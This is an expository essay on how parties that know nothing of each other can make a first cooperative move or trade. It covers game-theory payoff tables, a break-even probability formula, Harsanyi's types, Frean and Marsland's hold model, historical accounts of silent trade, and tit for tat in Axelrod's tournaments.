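# First moves toward cooperation and trade between parties that know nothing of each other

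## Why the first move between strangers is hard

Two parties that know nothing of each other can often both gain by cooperating, for instance by swapping goods that are worth more to the recipient than to the current owner. Philosophers, economists and game theorists have studied how such cooperation can begin without a shared history, reputation, language or court. Much of the difficulty lies in the first move, the earliest act by which one party accepts a risk or reveals something in the hope that the other will cooperate.

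Thomas Hobbes gave the classic statement of the problem in 1651, in *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, chapter 14 of *Leviathan*. He considered agreements to be carried out later, made where no government exists. "He that performeth first, has no assurance the other will perform after", he wrote, because words are too weak to restrain ambition, avarice and anger unless people fear some coercive power. Any reasonable suspicion therefore voids such an agreement, whereas under a government that can compel both sides it is binding, and the party due to go first must do so. Hobbes allowed one weak substitute for government, an oath each party swears by the god it fears. But he did not count an oath sworn in any religion other than the swearer's own, so even this remedy requires knowing something about the other side's religion.

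In the next chapter, *Of Other Laws of Nature*, Hobbes argued that once the first party has performed, it is not against reason for the second to perform too. Nobody survives a state of war without confederates, he reasoned, and a known promise-breaker can join or stay in a confederation only through other people's mistakes. This argument doesn't apply to two strangers who meet once and part, because nobody whose help the cheat will want later learns of the breach.

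### Four games

Game theorists study situations like these with small tables of payoffs. In the tables below, the first number in each cell goes to the party choosing the row and the second to the party choosing the column.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) illustrates the best-known of these games with a swap of caps. Rose has a red cap, Bill has a blue one, and each would prefer the other's color. Suppose each values their own cap at 1, the other's at 2 and both together at 3. Each chooses whether to give or keep their cap without seeing the other's choice.

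| Prisoner's dilemma | Bill gives | Bill keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose gives** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Rose keeps** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Bill gives his cap, Rose gets 3 by keeping hers and 2 by giving it. If Bill keeps his, she gets 1 by keeping and 0 by giving. Keeping *dominates* giving, meaning that it is better for her whatever Bill does, and the same holds for Bill. So both keep, and each gets 1, although a swap would have given each 2. Mutual keeping is also the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. The swap is not an equilibrium because either party could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by keeping its cap. Rose needs to know only her own payoffs to see that keeping is better for her, so learning more about Bill's taste in caps would not change her choice.

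In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Stag is the best reply to stag and hare is the best reply to hare, so the game has two equilibria, and both hunters prefer the one in which they hunt stag. A hunter who goes for hare does so because he doubts that the other will turn up for the stag, not because he wants to exploit him.

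In the trust game, one player hands over something that grows in value, and the other then decides how much to return. In the simplest version, the first player has one unit, which triples if she hands it over, and the second player can return two units or none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a similar case from David Hume, in which two farmers have corn that ripens a day apart. The one who would have to help first expects nothing back, so neither helps and both lose their harvests.

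| Trust game | Second would return two | Second would keep all |
|---|---|---|
| **First hands over** | 2, 1 | 0, 3 |
| **First holds back** | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

The first player can reason backward. Once the second player holds three units, he gets 3 by keeping them and 1 by returning two. She expects him to keep them, so she holds back. This is the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer the outcome in the top left cell.

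Finally, in a pure coordination game, nobody has any reason to cheat or play safe. For example, two radio operators might want to use the same channel and not care which.

| Pure coordination | Other uses channel A | Other uses channel B |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses channel A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Uses channel B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both matching choices are equilibria. If each operator picks at random, they miss each other half the time despite wanting exactly the same thing.

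A visible first move has very different effects in these games. A hunter who is seen setting off after the stag gives the other good reason to follow, and an operator who hears the other on channel A knows to use A too. But if Rose hands over her cap first, she only gives Bill the chance to leave with two. The first move is hard for a stranger because it may not know which of these situations it is in.

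### What a stranger may not know

Strangers can fail to cooperate because one doesn't know what the other values, even when neither has a motive to cheat. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, give the example of two researchers choosing between problems C and D. Row is happy with either problem so long as they work on it together, while Column prefers C whatever Row does. If Row knew this, both would choose C and get their best result. If she doesn't, then with the payoffs in the example she should choose C only if she thinks Column is more than about 52% likely to choose it. Otherwise she picks D, and they work apart.

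The other's *disposition to cheat* is a separate matter. Rose may know exactly what Bill would pay for a red cap and still not know whether he keeps his word when breaking it would profit him. This uncertainty stops Hobbes's first performer. It is a problem in the trust game and in any swap where one side delivers before the other, and it remains after the two have agreed on every term.

Without a shared *code or conventions*, the parties may never be able to discuss terms. Dafoe and colleagues point out that even two agents with identical interests and an unlimited channel need some common ground to interpret each other's messages, and that with none, every signal is meaningless. Hobbes similarly ruled out covenants with animals because they do not understand our speech and so cannot accept an offer. The lack of a code prevents promises and requests, and it also makes acts ambiguous. A party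 that leaves food at a border cannot be sure that the other side will see it as a gift.

A party's *alternatives to a deal* determine what it will settle for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an optional prisoner's dilemma in which either player may decline to play and collect a sure payoff between the one for mutual defection and the one for mutual cooperation. If that payoff is 1.5 in the cap game, Rose still does best to keep her cap if Bill gives, but if Bill keeps, she now does better to walk away, so keeping no longer dominates. If instead Bill has an offer worth 2.5 elsewhere, he will refuse a swap worth 2. Rose sees only that he refuses, and cannot tell whether he distrusts her or has a better offer. Not knowing each other's alternatives keeps the parties from agreeing on terms.

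Last, a party may not know whether the other exists. Anyone who broadcasts into space or leaves goods on a seemingly empty shore is certain to use up energy or give up goods, but can benefit only if somebody is there. This can stop a party from even looking for a partner. It also makes silence hard to interpret, because no reply may mean that the other party refused, missed the message or doesn't exist.

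### How sure a first mover must be

Some of this uncertainty can go into a single number. Let *b* be what the first mover gains, compared with staying put, if the other party reciprocates, and let *c* be what it loses if the other does not. With a probability *p* of reciprocation, the average result of moving is

*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*.

This is above zero, and moving beats staying put, when

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

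A trader leaves out goods worth 2 to her and hopes to find goods worth 5 in their place. She stands to gain 3 or lose 2, so she should move if she thinks the chance that the other party will reciprocate is above 40%. At 50% she gains half a unit on average, and at 30% she loses half a unit. The threshold depends only on the ratio of gain to loss, so it is still 40% with 30 to gain and 20 to lose.

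The formula gives a minimum probability of 50% for the trust game above and 75% for the stag hunt, where a hunter gives up a sure 3 for a chance at 4. In the cap game with simultaneous choices, no probability is high enough, because Rose ends up 1 worse off by giving, whatever Bill does. The formula applies to her only if she goes first and Bill's choice responds to hers, in which case she also needs 50%.

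The chance that the other party reciprocates is the chance that it exists times the chance that it is honest if it does. Suppose the trader thinks there is a 10% chance that anyone is out there, and that she loses her goods if nobody is. Even if any partner would be perfectly honest, her chance of reciprocation is at most 10%, so the move is worth making only if the possible gain is more than nine times the possible loss.

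People in experiments do not seem to follow this rule, or at least not with money as their only aim. In *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) had people play a trust game with an anonymous counterpart, with no reputation from repeated play, binding contracts or threats of punishment. Many trusted anyway, but first movers lost money on average. Many later studies have found the same, according to *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006). First movers may expect too much of others, or they may send money for reasons besides profit. In either case, how often people trust in the laboratory is poor evidence of when a first move is worth making. First movers also knew something about their anonymous counterparts, who were other people playing by rules that both sides understood.

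### Where the probability comes from

A shopkeeper can judge a new customer by earlier ones, but a party facing something of a kind it has never met has no such record. How likely the other is to cooperate may also depend on the other's own guesses. If the two strangers are Rose and Bill, what Rose should do depends on what she thinks Bill wants, on what she thinks Bill thinks she wants, and so on without end.

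Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, avoided this regress by bundling everything a player privately knows about itself, including its values, resources and beliefs, into a *type*. In his model, a lottery before play begins draws a type for each player from a joint probability distribution. Each player learns only its own type, but both know the distribution, which is called the *common prior*. One can also picture the players as random draws from hypothetical populations with a known mix of types. Each player now knows all the rules of the game, including the lottery, and is uncertain only about the other's type, so ordinary tools such as Nash equilibrium apply again.

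A player's own type can be evidence about a stranger's type, provided the prior links the two. Suppose that in 45% of draws both players are reciprocators, in 35% both are cheats, and in the remaining 20% there is one of each, with either player equally likely to be the cheat. Reciprocators make up 55% of all players, but a reciprocator can conclude that the other player is also one with probability 45/(45 + 10), or about 82%. By the same calculation, a cheat puts the chance that the other is a reciprocator at 22%. If a first mover gains 3 when the other reciprocates and loses 2 when the other cheats, a reciprocator should make the first move and a cheat should not.

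Harsanyi showed that ignorance of what the other side can do reduces to ignorance of its payoffs, since an option that a player lacks can be modelled as one with a payoff so low that the player would never choose it. A modeller could even treat a partner who does not exist as a type that never responds. The lack of a shared code fits Harsanyi's model less well, because the model assumes that both players understand the game they are in.

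The main objection is to the common prior itself. Economists usually defend it with the Harsanyi doctrine, which holds that people with the same information would assign the same probabilities, so any difference in their beliefs must come from a difference in information. In *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, Hellman (2007) objects that there was never a time when everyone had the same information. From birth, people take in different data and filter it through different models of the world. Gul (1998) argues in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* that if all that exists is what each player believes now, including beliefs about the other's beliefs, then the "prior stage" at which they supposedly agreed has no meaning. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asks why economists readily let people differ in their preferences but in practice refuse to let them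 differ in their probabilities.

The objection also has a mathematical side. Hellman proved that for two players, outside one special class of belief structures, the structures with a common prior are "nowhere dense", which means roughly that arbitrarily small changes in the players' beliefs can destroy the common prior. The theory can still be used without the assumption, because Harsanyi extended it to players whose probabilities could not come from a common prior. But it then predicts much less, since each player must guess the other's prior as well as its type.

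I think the complaint hits some first moves much harder than others, and the difference lies in what the other party must believe.

In the trust game, the second player sees the first move before he chooses, so the first player needs only her own estimate of how he will respond. Her estimate can be bad, but he does not have to agree with it. In a stag hunt with simultaneous choices, each hunter must also judge whether the other expects him to come, so the lack of a common prior seriously hinders coordination.

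A party that refuses to make up a probability could use the worst-case rule, or *maximin*, and choose the option whose worst result is best. In the stag hunt, the worst result is 0 for hunting stag and 3 for hunting hare, so the party hunts hare. In the trust game, it holds back. A party following this rule rejects every first move that could leave it worse off than staying put, whether the possible gain is 3 or 3,000, so two parties that both follow it never start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that maximin makes more sense in zero-sum games, where a rational opponent is trying to minimise one's score. A partner in a stag hunt may be happy to see the other do well.

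Another rule, *indifference*, is to treat all possibilities as equally likely when nothing is known about them. Under this rule, the stag hunter hunts hare, since 50% is below the required 75%, and the trader with the 40% threshold goes ahead. But the result depends on how the possibilities are divided. The trader gets 50% and moves if she lists only "reciprocates" and "cheats", but if she adds "never notices the goods", the probability of reciprocation falls to 33% and she does not move.

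### One meeting or many, with or without messages

The discussion so far has concerned a single meeting. If the two parties expect to meet again, a party that cheats risks losing later gains, and strategies such as tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other party's last move, become possible. But players who know which meeting will be the last, and who reason all the way through, will not cooperate at all. They will defect in the last round whatever happens before it, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first.

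Cooperation is easier when dealings have no fixed end, but each party must still judge whether the stranger will cooperate. *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (Maor and Solan, 2018) studies a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, in which neither player knows how patient the other is. Patience is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player puts on the next round's payoff relative to this one's. Cooperative players follow a "grim trigger" strategy, cooperating until the other defects and then defecting forever. If each player knows the other's patience, cooperation can last when both put a weight of at least one third on the next round. If they don't know, each must also think it likely enough that the other will cooperate, which depends on what the other believes about them.

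The more patient a player is, the less likely the other player's cooperation needs to be for cooperating first to be worthwhile. For a weight λ above one third, cooperating rather than defecting from the start gains (3λ − 1)/(1 − λ) against a cooperator and loses 1 against a defector. By the break-even formula, the chance that the other will cooperate must therefore be at least (1 − λ)/(2λ). This minimum is 50% for a player with a weight of 0.5 and about 6% for one with a weight of 0.9.

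Talking changes some games more than others. Dafoe and colleagues observe that in the stag hunt, a hunter who says "stag" and is believed has a reason to hunt stag, because the other hunter will now do so too. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate gives the speaker no reason to keep it, and a cheat would make the same promise. A binding commitment to cooperate if and only if the other does would solve the problem, but strangers would need a way to bind themselves that both can check.

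Communication may also be one-way. Hobbes held that people cannot make a covenant with God except through revelation or an intermediary, because otherwise they do not know whether God has accepted. A party that sends messages and never hears back has much the same problem. If neither side can send anything or observe what the other does, each can act only on its prediction of the other, as in acausal trade.

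## Swaps arranged so that neither side can take both goods

Rose could not safely hand over her cap first, because Bill could then walk off with both goods. If something physically stopped him from leaving, she would not need to know whether he was honest. In *Holds enable one-shot reciprocal exchange*, Frean and Marsland (2022) worked out what that restraint must be when two strangers meet once, with no third party and no reputation at stake.

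### Holding on to the goods or to each other

In the computer model, each of two agents starts with a good that it values at 1 and wants the other's good, which it values at 4. An agent gets 1 if nobody trades, 4 from a swap, 5 if it leaves with both goods and 0 if it leaves with neither, so the payoffs are ranked as in the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent tries to leave with as much value as it can, and swapping is not itself a goal.

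A *hold* is anything that prevents the other agent from using a good or from leaving, such as a grip on a rug or on someone's arm. Each agent can have a hold on its own good, on the other's good and on the other agent. Each of these three holds is either on or off, so one agent has 2³ = 8 possible states and the pair has 8 × 8 = 64. At each step of the model, a randomly chosen agent can take or release one hold, pass, or try to leave. It cannot leave if that would break a hold. The encounter ends when one agent leaves, and each then scores the goods it is holding.

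The agents find their strategies by *value iteration*, a method that starts from arbitrary guesses about how good each state is and corrects them repeatedly. An agent rates an action by its immediate reward or cost plus γ times the value of the state that follows, where γ is the weight it puts on the future. The value of a state to agent A is then

*V*(A) = *β* × (A's rating of A's best action) + (1 − *β*) × (A's rating of the action that is best for B),

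where *β* is the chance that A acts next. So A assumes that B will do whatever is best for B, including running off with both goods. Frean and Marsland ran the model 100 times for each set of parameters, and it usually settled within 100 steps.

When both agents can hold the same object at once, they find a safe swap. In one order of moves that works, Rose and Bill need to hold only one of the caps at the same time.

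| Move | Rose is holding | Bill is holding |
|---|---|---|
| Start | red | blue |
| Rose grips the blue cap | red, blue | blue |
| Rose lets go of the red cap | blue | blue |
| Bill picks up the red cap | blue | red, blue |
| Bill lets go of the blue cap | blue | red |

After her first move, Rose has a hand on both caps, but she cannot leave with both because Bill still grips the blue one. After Bill picks up the red cap, he is in the same position. The best he can do is let go of the blue cap and leave with the red one, which is worth 4 to him.

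Two people can't easily grip the same coin, so Frean and Marsland also let the agents hold each other. One agent grabs the other and drops its own good. The second agent picks it up and briefly has both goods, but cannot leave. The second agent then drops its original good, and the first lets go only after picking that good up.

If two agents can't hold the same object or each other, they find no satisfactory swap and leave with what they brought. Rose would have to put her cap down while Bill still had his, and he could pick it up and go. Bill has the same problem if he goes first.

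People rarely take hold of each other when they trade. Frean and Marsland suggest that everyday exchanges rely instead on an *implicit hold*, in which each party lets go without holding anything because it believes it could still grab the other if the other tried to leave. In some versions of the model, leaving can take several steps, which gives the other agent time to react. The agents then find a quicker swap with less contact, though it is not completely safe, and they settle on it when the model penalizes taking hold of something. Many supermarkets have a similar arrangement, with a one-way turnstile at the entrance and no way out except past the checkouts.

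The quick swap needs a bigger gain to be worthwhile. With shared holds on the goods, the agents swapped in every run, even when the wanted good was worth only 1.2 and their own was worth 1. With only an implicit hold, they left without trading unless the wanted good was worth 2. The break-even formula gives some idea of why. A party that risks a good worth 1 needs a 50% chance of success if the wanted good is worth 2, but about 83% if it is worth only 1.2.

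The agents also needed to be patient, and they generally stopped trading when γ fell below 0.8. A good worth 4 that arrives after four steps is worth about 1.6 now if γ is 0.8, but just under 1 if γ is 0.7, less than the good already in hand. Random errors mattered much less, and the solutions stayed the same even with 25% noise.

A more troubling result is that when agents value the goods unequally, one that would lose from the exchange can be forced into it if the other gets a hold first. So a hold prevents one kind of theft, but it also lets the stronger or quicker agent impose a trade that the other doesn't want.

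The model's agents also have an advantage that real strangers lack. Each agent's calculation uses the other's best action, and the two sets of ratings settle together over many rounds. The result shows that a safe sequence exists and that neither agent gains by departing from it, but not that two parties who have never met would both recognise the sequence the first time. For example, if a stranger suddenly grips Bill's cap, Bill may well think he is being robbed.

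### Silent trade

Some parties may be too afraid of each other to come within arm's reach. Travellers and historians have long described *silent trade*, in which the two sides exchange goods without meeting. The oldest known account, about 2,500 years old, is in Herodotus's *Histories* (translated by Godley, 1920). In it, Carthaginian traders sail to a place on the African coast beyond the Pillars of Heracles, lay out their cargo along the beach, return to their ships and light a smoky fire. The local people see the smoke, come down to the sea, put down gold and withdraw.

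The Carthaginians then come ashore and look at the gold. If they think it a fair price, they take it and leave. If not, they go back aboard and wait, and the local people add more gold until the sailors are satisfied. Herodotus reports the Carthaginians' claim that neither side cheats. The sailors do not touch the gold until it matches the value of the cargo, and the local people do not touch the cargo until the sailors have taken the gold.

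Other reports describe different ways of finding a price. Henry Forbes, a naturalist who travelled in Sumatra around 1880, wrote that the Kubu, a forest people, put out their produce and a Malay trader laid cloth and knives beside it. If the Kubu thought the offer too low, they took back part of their produce instead of waiting for more cloth. Gongs signalled when each side had finished. According to Robert Knox's 1681 book on Ceylon, Vedda hunters who wanted arrows hung meat in a smith's shop at night, along with a leaf cut to the shape they wanted.

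Withdrawing protects the people but not the goods. The local people can take the cargo and keep their gold when they reach the beach, and the Carthaginians can take the gold and reload the cargo when they return. As Harrison (2022) points out in *History as Contagion?*, nothing in the story stops the Carthaginians from holding out for an absurd amount of gold, and Herodotus does not consider that the local people might leave with theirs.

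A few reports mention a deterrent. Knox heard that if a smith took the meat and made no arrows, the Vedda would sooner or later shoot him in the night. Emil Torday wrote in 1925 that when Pygmy hunters left meat for Congolese villagers, the villagers paid in full because the hunters were watching and a cheat would be found dead with a poisoned arrow in his side. These threats would work much like an implicit hold that extends beyond the exchange itself. They depend on the cheat staying where the other side can find him, as a village smith would but a trader on a passing ship would not.

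### Whether silent trade happened

The historian Paulo de Moraes Farias made the main case against the West African reports in *Silent Trade* (1974) and revised it in *Comércio mudo* (2020). He noted, following earlier critics, that no first-hand account exists and that the best-informed Arab writers do not mention the practice. In the 1340s, for example, al-ʿUmarī drew on people who had known Mali's ruler, Mansa Musa, to write about the country. They discussed gold and the people who mined it, but al-ʿUmarī's passage on silent trade came from someone else, who had apparently never been to Mali.

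One of the most cited texts gives reason to doubt that the practice existed. Yāqūt, writing in the 13th century, described merchants who beat drums, left their goods and came back to find gold beside them. But in his opening lines, which later writers dropped or ignored, the merchants hire brokers and assayers in Ghana for their dealings with the gold's owners. Farias argues that hiring brokers would be pointless if the owners could never be seen or spoken to.

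André Álvares d'Almada, an officer from the Cape Verde islands, visited a gold market on the Gambia in 1578 to find out whether its traders were buying copper goods to be melted down for Ottoman cannon. He described the traders' fine scales and brass weights and asked where they got their gold, but did not mention silent trade. Valentim Fernandes had concluded in 1507 that African merchants told stories of silent trade to protect their monopoly.

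Repetition made the story look better supported than it was. The 15th-century Venetian captain Alvise Cadamosto reasoned, "Since it is related by so many we can accept it as true." But many of the writers borrowed from each other. Cook (2020) observes in *Phantom Africa* that narrators always set the scene just beyond the places they had visited, where their information became second-hand.

The story may still have helped real trade to begin. Farias suggests that it encouraged Muslim merchants to cross the Sahara by presenting honest exchange as possible even with people many of them imagined were lawless and violent. If so, a false report had some of the same effect as a reputation, because it raised the merchants' estimate of the chance that a stranger would reciprocate.

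The evidence is less clear outside West Africa. Woodburn (2016), in *Silent trade with outsiders*, collected reports about hunter-gatherers and other nomads in Africa and Asia, and found almost no eyewitness accounts. Most of the reports came from the nomads' neighbours, who looked down on them. The Bacwa of southern Zaire denied their neighbours' story outright, and a researcher in Malaya in 1924 found no Semang who remembered trading that way. Some reports may also describe people who dealt with each other openly at other times. Woodburn compares this to English milkmen leaving bottles on the doorstep before dawn, when neither they nor their customers are trying to avoid each other.

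Even so, Woodburn thinks it very probable that some of the reports are accurate. He argues that if writers were only copying Herodotus, it would be odd for so many cases to involve hunters and neighboring farmers. The hunters also had good reasons to keep away, including slave raids and, as he added later, infectious disease. Harrison likewise sees no need either to accept every such story or to dismiss them all as baseless.

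I find the case against silent trade in West African gold convincing, mainly because well-informed writers who had every reason to mention it did not. Woodburn's argument makes some of the hunter-gatherer cases plausible, but even these provide little evidence about first moves. A Malay trader who beats a gong "in a particular way" at a known meeting place is following a routine, and the reports rarely describe how such routines began.

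The best-documented use of the method at first contact comes from Brazil, where the Villas Boas brothers hung up beads and machetes as gifts to show isolated forest groups that they were friendly, and sometimes received goods in return. Woodburn distinguishes this from regular silent trade because such exchanges tend to end once the two sides are at peace.

### Hostages and escrow

A party that cannot hold the other's goods or body may be able to hold a *hostage*, something else the other wants back. In Frean and Marsland's payoffs, Bill gets 4 by swapping and 5 by taking Rose's good and keeping his own. If he first gives Rose a hostage that he values at more than the 1 he would gain by cheating, he does better to complete the swap and get it back.

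But Rose now has to return it. If the hostage is a gold ring that she would like to keep, Bill has only exchanged one risk for another. A better choice would be something worth a lot to Bill and almost nothing to anyone else, such as a family portrait. Even then, Rose could demand extra payment for its return.

Merchants have also held people as security. Lovejoy and Richardson (2001), in *The Business of Slaving*, show that European slave merchants in western Africa between about 1600 and 1810 relied on human pawns to protect credit in many places, but not all. This could protect the lender, but it put the danger on people who were not parties to the bargain.

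Under *escrow*, a third party takes both goods and releases them only when both have arrived. Neither trader ever has access to both goods, so the traders have to trust the holder but not each other. Hosts in some West African trading networks did something close to this. They took goods on deposit and could sell them while the owners were away. Farias thinks some of the tales of invisible traders may be based on such brokers.

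Anyone who holds or guards the goods also expects payment. In a French account of 1683, soldiers watched over a supposedly silent market south of the Sahara, and their commander punished troublemakers from either side. He took an ounce of every pound of gold and a twelfth of the salt. If the details are right, security cost the merchants about as much as a modest tax.

### Exchange in equal parcels

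Without a hold or a third party, the two sides can still divide the goods to limit what either can steal. Suppose a trader has ten sacks of salt and a stranger has ten sacks of grain. Each values their own sacks at 1 apiece and the other's at 4. If the trader sends all her salt first, she risks 10 to gain 30, so by the break-even formula she needs a 25% chance that the stranger will reciprocate.

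If she sends one sack and waits for one in return before sending the next, she never risks more than 1. Suppose for simplicity that the stranger either completes the whole exchange or keeps the first sack and sends nothing. She then stands to gain 30 or lose 1, so the first sack is worth sending if the chance that he completes the exchange is just over 3%. She does better if he cheats later. If he sends a sack in return for each of her first nine but not for the tenth, she has given up 10 and received 36, a gain of 26.

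In an account from Timor that Harrison quotes, merchants land their goods on the beach a little at a time. Each extra delivery takes time and effort, though. In the example, each side gains 3 from swapping one sack for another, so the method fails if the time and effort of a single round of deliveries outweigh that gain for either side. It also fails for goods like boats, which are of little use in pieces.

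The more serious problem is that once the trader has sent her tenth sack, the stranger has no further deliveries to lose, and he gains 1 by keeping his own last sack. If she foresees this, she keeps her tenth sack too. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier sack, as in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, so the exchange never begins. Cutting the sacks into smaller parcels doesn't help, because there is still a last parcel.

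The argument assumes that the stranger will cheat for any gain, however small. Suppose guilt or fear of retaliation makes cheating feel like a loss of 2 to him. He would still cheat to keep ten sacks worth 10, but not to keep one sack worth 1. The last exchange is then safe, so the backward reasoning cannot start. The stranger may feel neither guilt nor fear, but in that case she loses at most one sack by finding out.

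A hostage can also secure the last parcel. If the trader sent all her salt at once, she would need a hostage that the stranger valued at more than 10. If they exchange one sack at a time, a hostage worth slightly more than 1 to him is enough, provided he expects to get it back. If he cheated before the last exchange, he would also lose the remaining trade.

### When the parties are out of reach

A hold works only if one party can physically reach the other or the goods, and escrow works only if both already trust the same third party. Two strangers who know nothing of each other may have neither such access nor a third party they both trust, so these arrangements may seem to assume away the problem.

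The objection is right about how far these methods extend, but it does not undermine Frean and Marsland's result, which concerns people who meet face to face. A shared hold does remove their need to know whether the other is honest. A more serious problem is that coming close enough to hold someone also lets them hold you. If the hunter-gatherers in Woodburn's cases kept their distance to avoid capture or infection, they could not have made their goods safer by standing next to the buyer. Even an implicit hold requires some idea of how fast and strong the other party is, which is hard to judge in something of an unfamiliar kind.

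Some goods also can't be taken back once given. If Rose tells Bill where to find water, she can't take the information back if he refuses to give her anything in return. She could tell him one part of the route at a time, but this works only if each part is useful to him or he expects to need the rest.

Escrow can work between traders who know nothing about each other, provided each has dealt with the broker before. The Ghanaian brokers in Yāqūt's account could serve northern merchants and southern gold sellers on that condition. But both relationships must already exist, so escrow cannot explain the first contact between two groups with no acquaintance in common.

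Trading in parcels requires only that the parties can divide their goods and deliver them. It needs no broker or physical grip, so it is the most promising of these methods for parties at a distance. But one side still has to send the first parcel, and the other has a selfish reason to respond only if it expects another parcel to follow.

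## Opening with cooperation and answering in kind

A stranger who answers one parcel in the hope of another is practising *direct reciprocity*, in which each party helps the other because the other has helped before and may do so again. According to *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, the biologist Robert Trivers set out the conditions under which this can work: the giver must give up little compared with what the receiver gains, and the two must be likely to meet again.

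The best-known strategy of this kind is tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other party's last move. So it loses out only in the first round to a party that always cheats.

### The price of a friendly opening

Suppose Rose and Bill have new goods to swap at every meeting, with the cap game's payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. After each meeting there is a 90% chance of another. With this *continuation probability*, they meet 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times on average, including the first. Rose's expected totals are as follows.

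| Rose's strategy | Bill plays tit for tat | Bill always keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | 20 | 9 |
| **Always keep** | 12 | 10 |

If Bill reciprocates, Rose earns 2 at each of ten meetings by playing tit for tat, for a total of 20. If she always keeps her goods instead, she earns 3 at the first meeting and 1 at each of the other nine, for a total of 12. Tit for tat thus earns her 8 more if Bill reciprocates, but 1 less if he always keeps, because she gives her goods away at the first meeting and gets nothing back. By the break-even formula, she should prefer tit for tat if the chance that Bill reciprocates is above 1/(8 + 1), or one in nine.

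For a continuation probability δ, the chance must exceed (1 − δ)/δ. This threshold is 67% when δ is 0.6, 25% when it is 0.8 and about 1% when it is 0.99. If δ is 0.5 or less, no chance is high enough.

The one-in-nine figure comes from comparing only two plans, and Rose has a sneakier third. She could keep her goods at the first meeting. If Bill keeps his too, she goes on keeping. If he gives, she makes amends by giving at the second meeting, while he retaliates by keeping, and they cooperate from the third meeting on. Against tit for tat this plan earns her 3 + 0 + 16.2 = 19.2, only 0.8 less than a friendly opening, and against a constant cheat it earns the full 10. A friendly opening beats it only if the chance of a reciprocator is above 56%.

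But the sneaky plan relies on forgiveness. If Bill reciprocates but never forgives a first offence, the plan earns Rose about 11 instead of 20. If half of all reciprocators are this unforgiving, a friendly opening is better whenever the chance that Bill is a reciprocator is above about 17%. And if Bill has the same sneaky plan, both keep at the first meeting, take each other for cheats and never cooperate.

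### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and one that moved at random, and the highest average score won. Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won both the first tournament, which had 14 entries, and the second, which had 63. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code running again and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the reruns, and a more elaborate program with similar behavior won 31%.

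Axelrod called a strategy "nice" if it was never the first to defect. Two nice programs earn 3 points each per round. A program that defects first gains 2 extra points in that round, but against a partner that retaliates it may then get 1 instead of 3 for many rounds. Tit for tat can never outscore its partner within a match. It won because it did well with many different partners, while more aggressive programs did badly against each other. A program called Tester, which opened with a defection to test whether its partner would retaliate and switched to cooperating if it did, came 46th.

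Opening with cooperation risked very little under the rules of Axelrod's tournament. He told entrants that each move had a 0.346% chance of being the last. With his payoffs, tit for tat therefore earns on average about 574 points more than constant defection against a reciprocator, and 1 point less against a constant defector. If at least one opponent in 575 is a reciprocator and the rest always defect, tit for tat does at least as well on average as constant defection.

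The field was also unusually cooperative. Entrants to the second tournament knew that tit for tat had won the first, and many designed their programs to resemble it or to cooperate with it. On average, programs cooperated in 75% of moves. The tournament is therefore good evidence of what works among reciprocators, but it provides little evidence of how common reciprocators are among strangers.

In *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Nachbar (1989) argued that cooperation succeeded in Axelrod's best-known simulation because of restrictions on which strategies could take part. The restricted game had many equilibria in which everyone cooperated and none in which everyone defected. In Nachbar's own simulations, which kept the equilibria of the full finite game, defectors eventually wiped out cooperation, though partial cooperation could flourish for a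 long time first.

Tit for tat also works badly when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they take turns defecting until another accident stops them. In the cap game, each would average 1.5 per round instead of 2. When Knight and colleagues reversed 1% of moves at random, average cooperation fell to 65% and tit for tat lost its lead. This matters for strangers without a shared code, who are more likely to mistake a friendly act for a hostile one.

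Tit for tat did worse in a more varied field too. In an error-free tournament of 272 strategies, automatically trained programs took most of the top places, and the best of Axelrod's original entries came 16th. The winner still cooperated on about three quarters of its moves.

### When both sides know the last round

If both parties know which round is the last, the backward reasoning described earlier leads them to defect from the start. People in experiments often cooperate anyway. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that cooperating can be rational if the players are slightly unsure about each other.

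Suppose Rose and Bill will play exactly 100 rounds. Rose thinks there is a 5% chance that Bill plays tit for tat and a 95% chance that he calculates what is best for him. She considers cooperating until he defects, and defecting herself only in the last round. With *N* rounds to go, this earns her 2*N* + 1 against tit for tat, while constant defection earns *N* + 2, so her plan gains her *N* − 1. If Bill is calculating and defects at once, she earns 1 less than she would by always defecting. Her plan therefore beats constant defection if the chance that he plays tit for tat is above 1/*N*. At 5%, this is true whenever more than 20 rounds remain.

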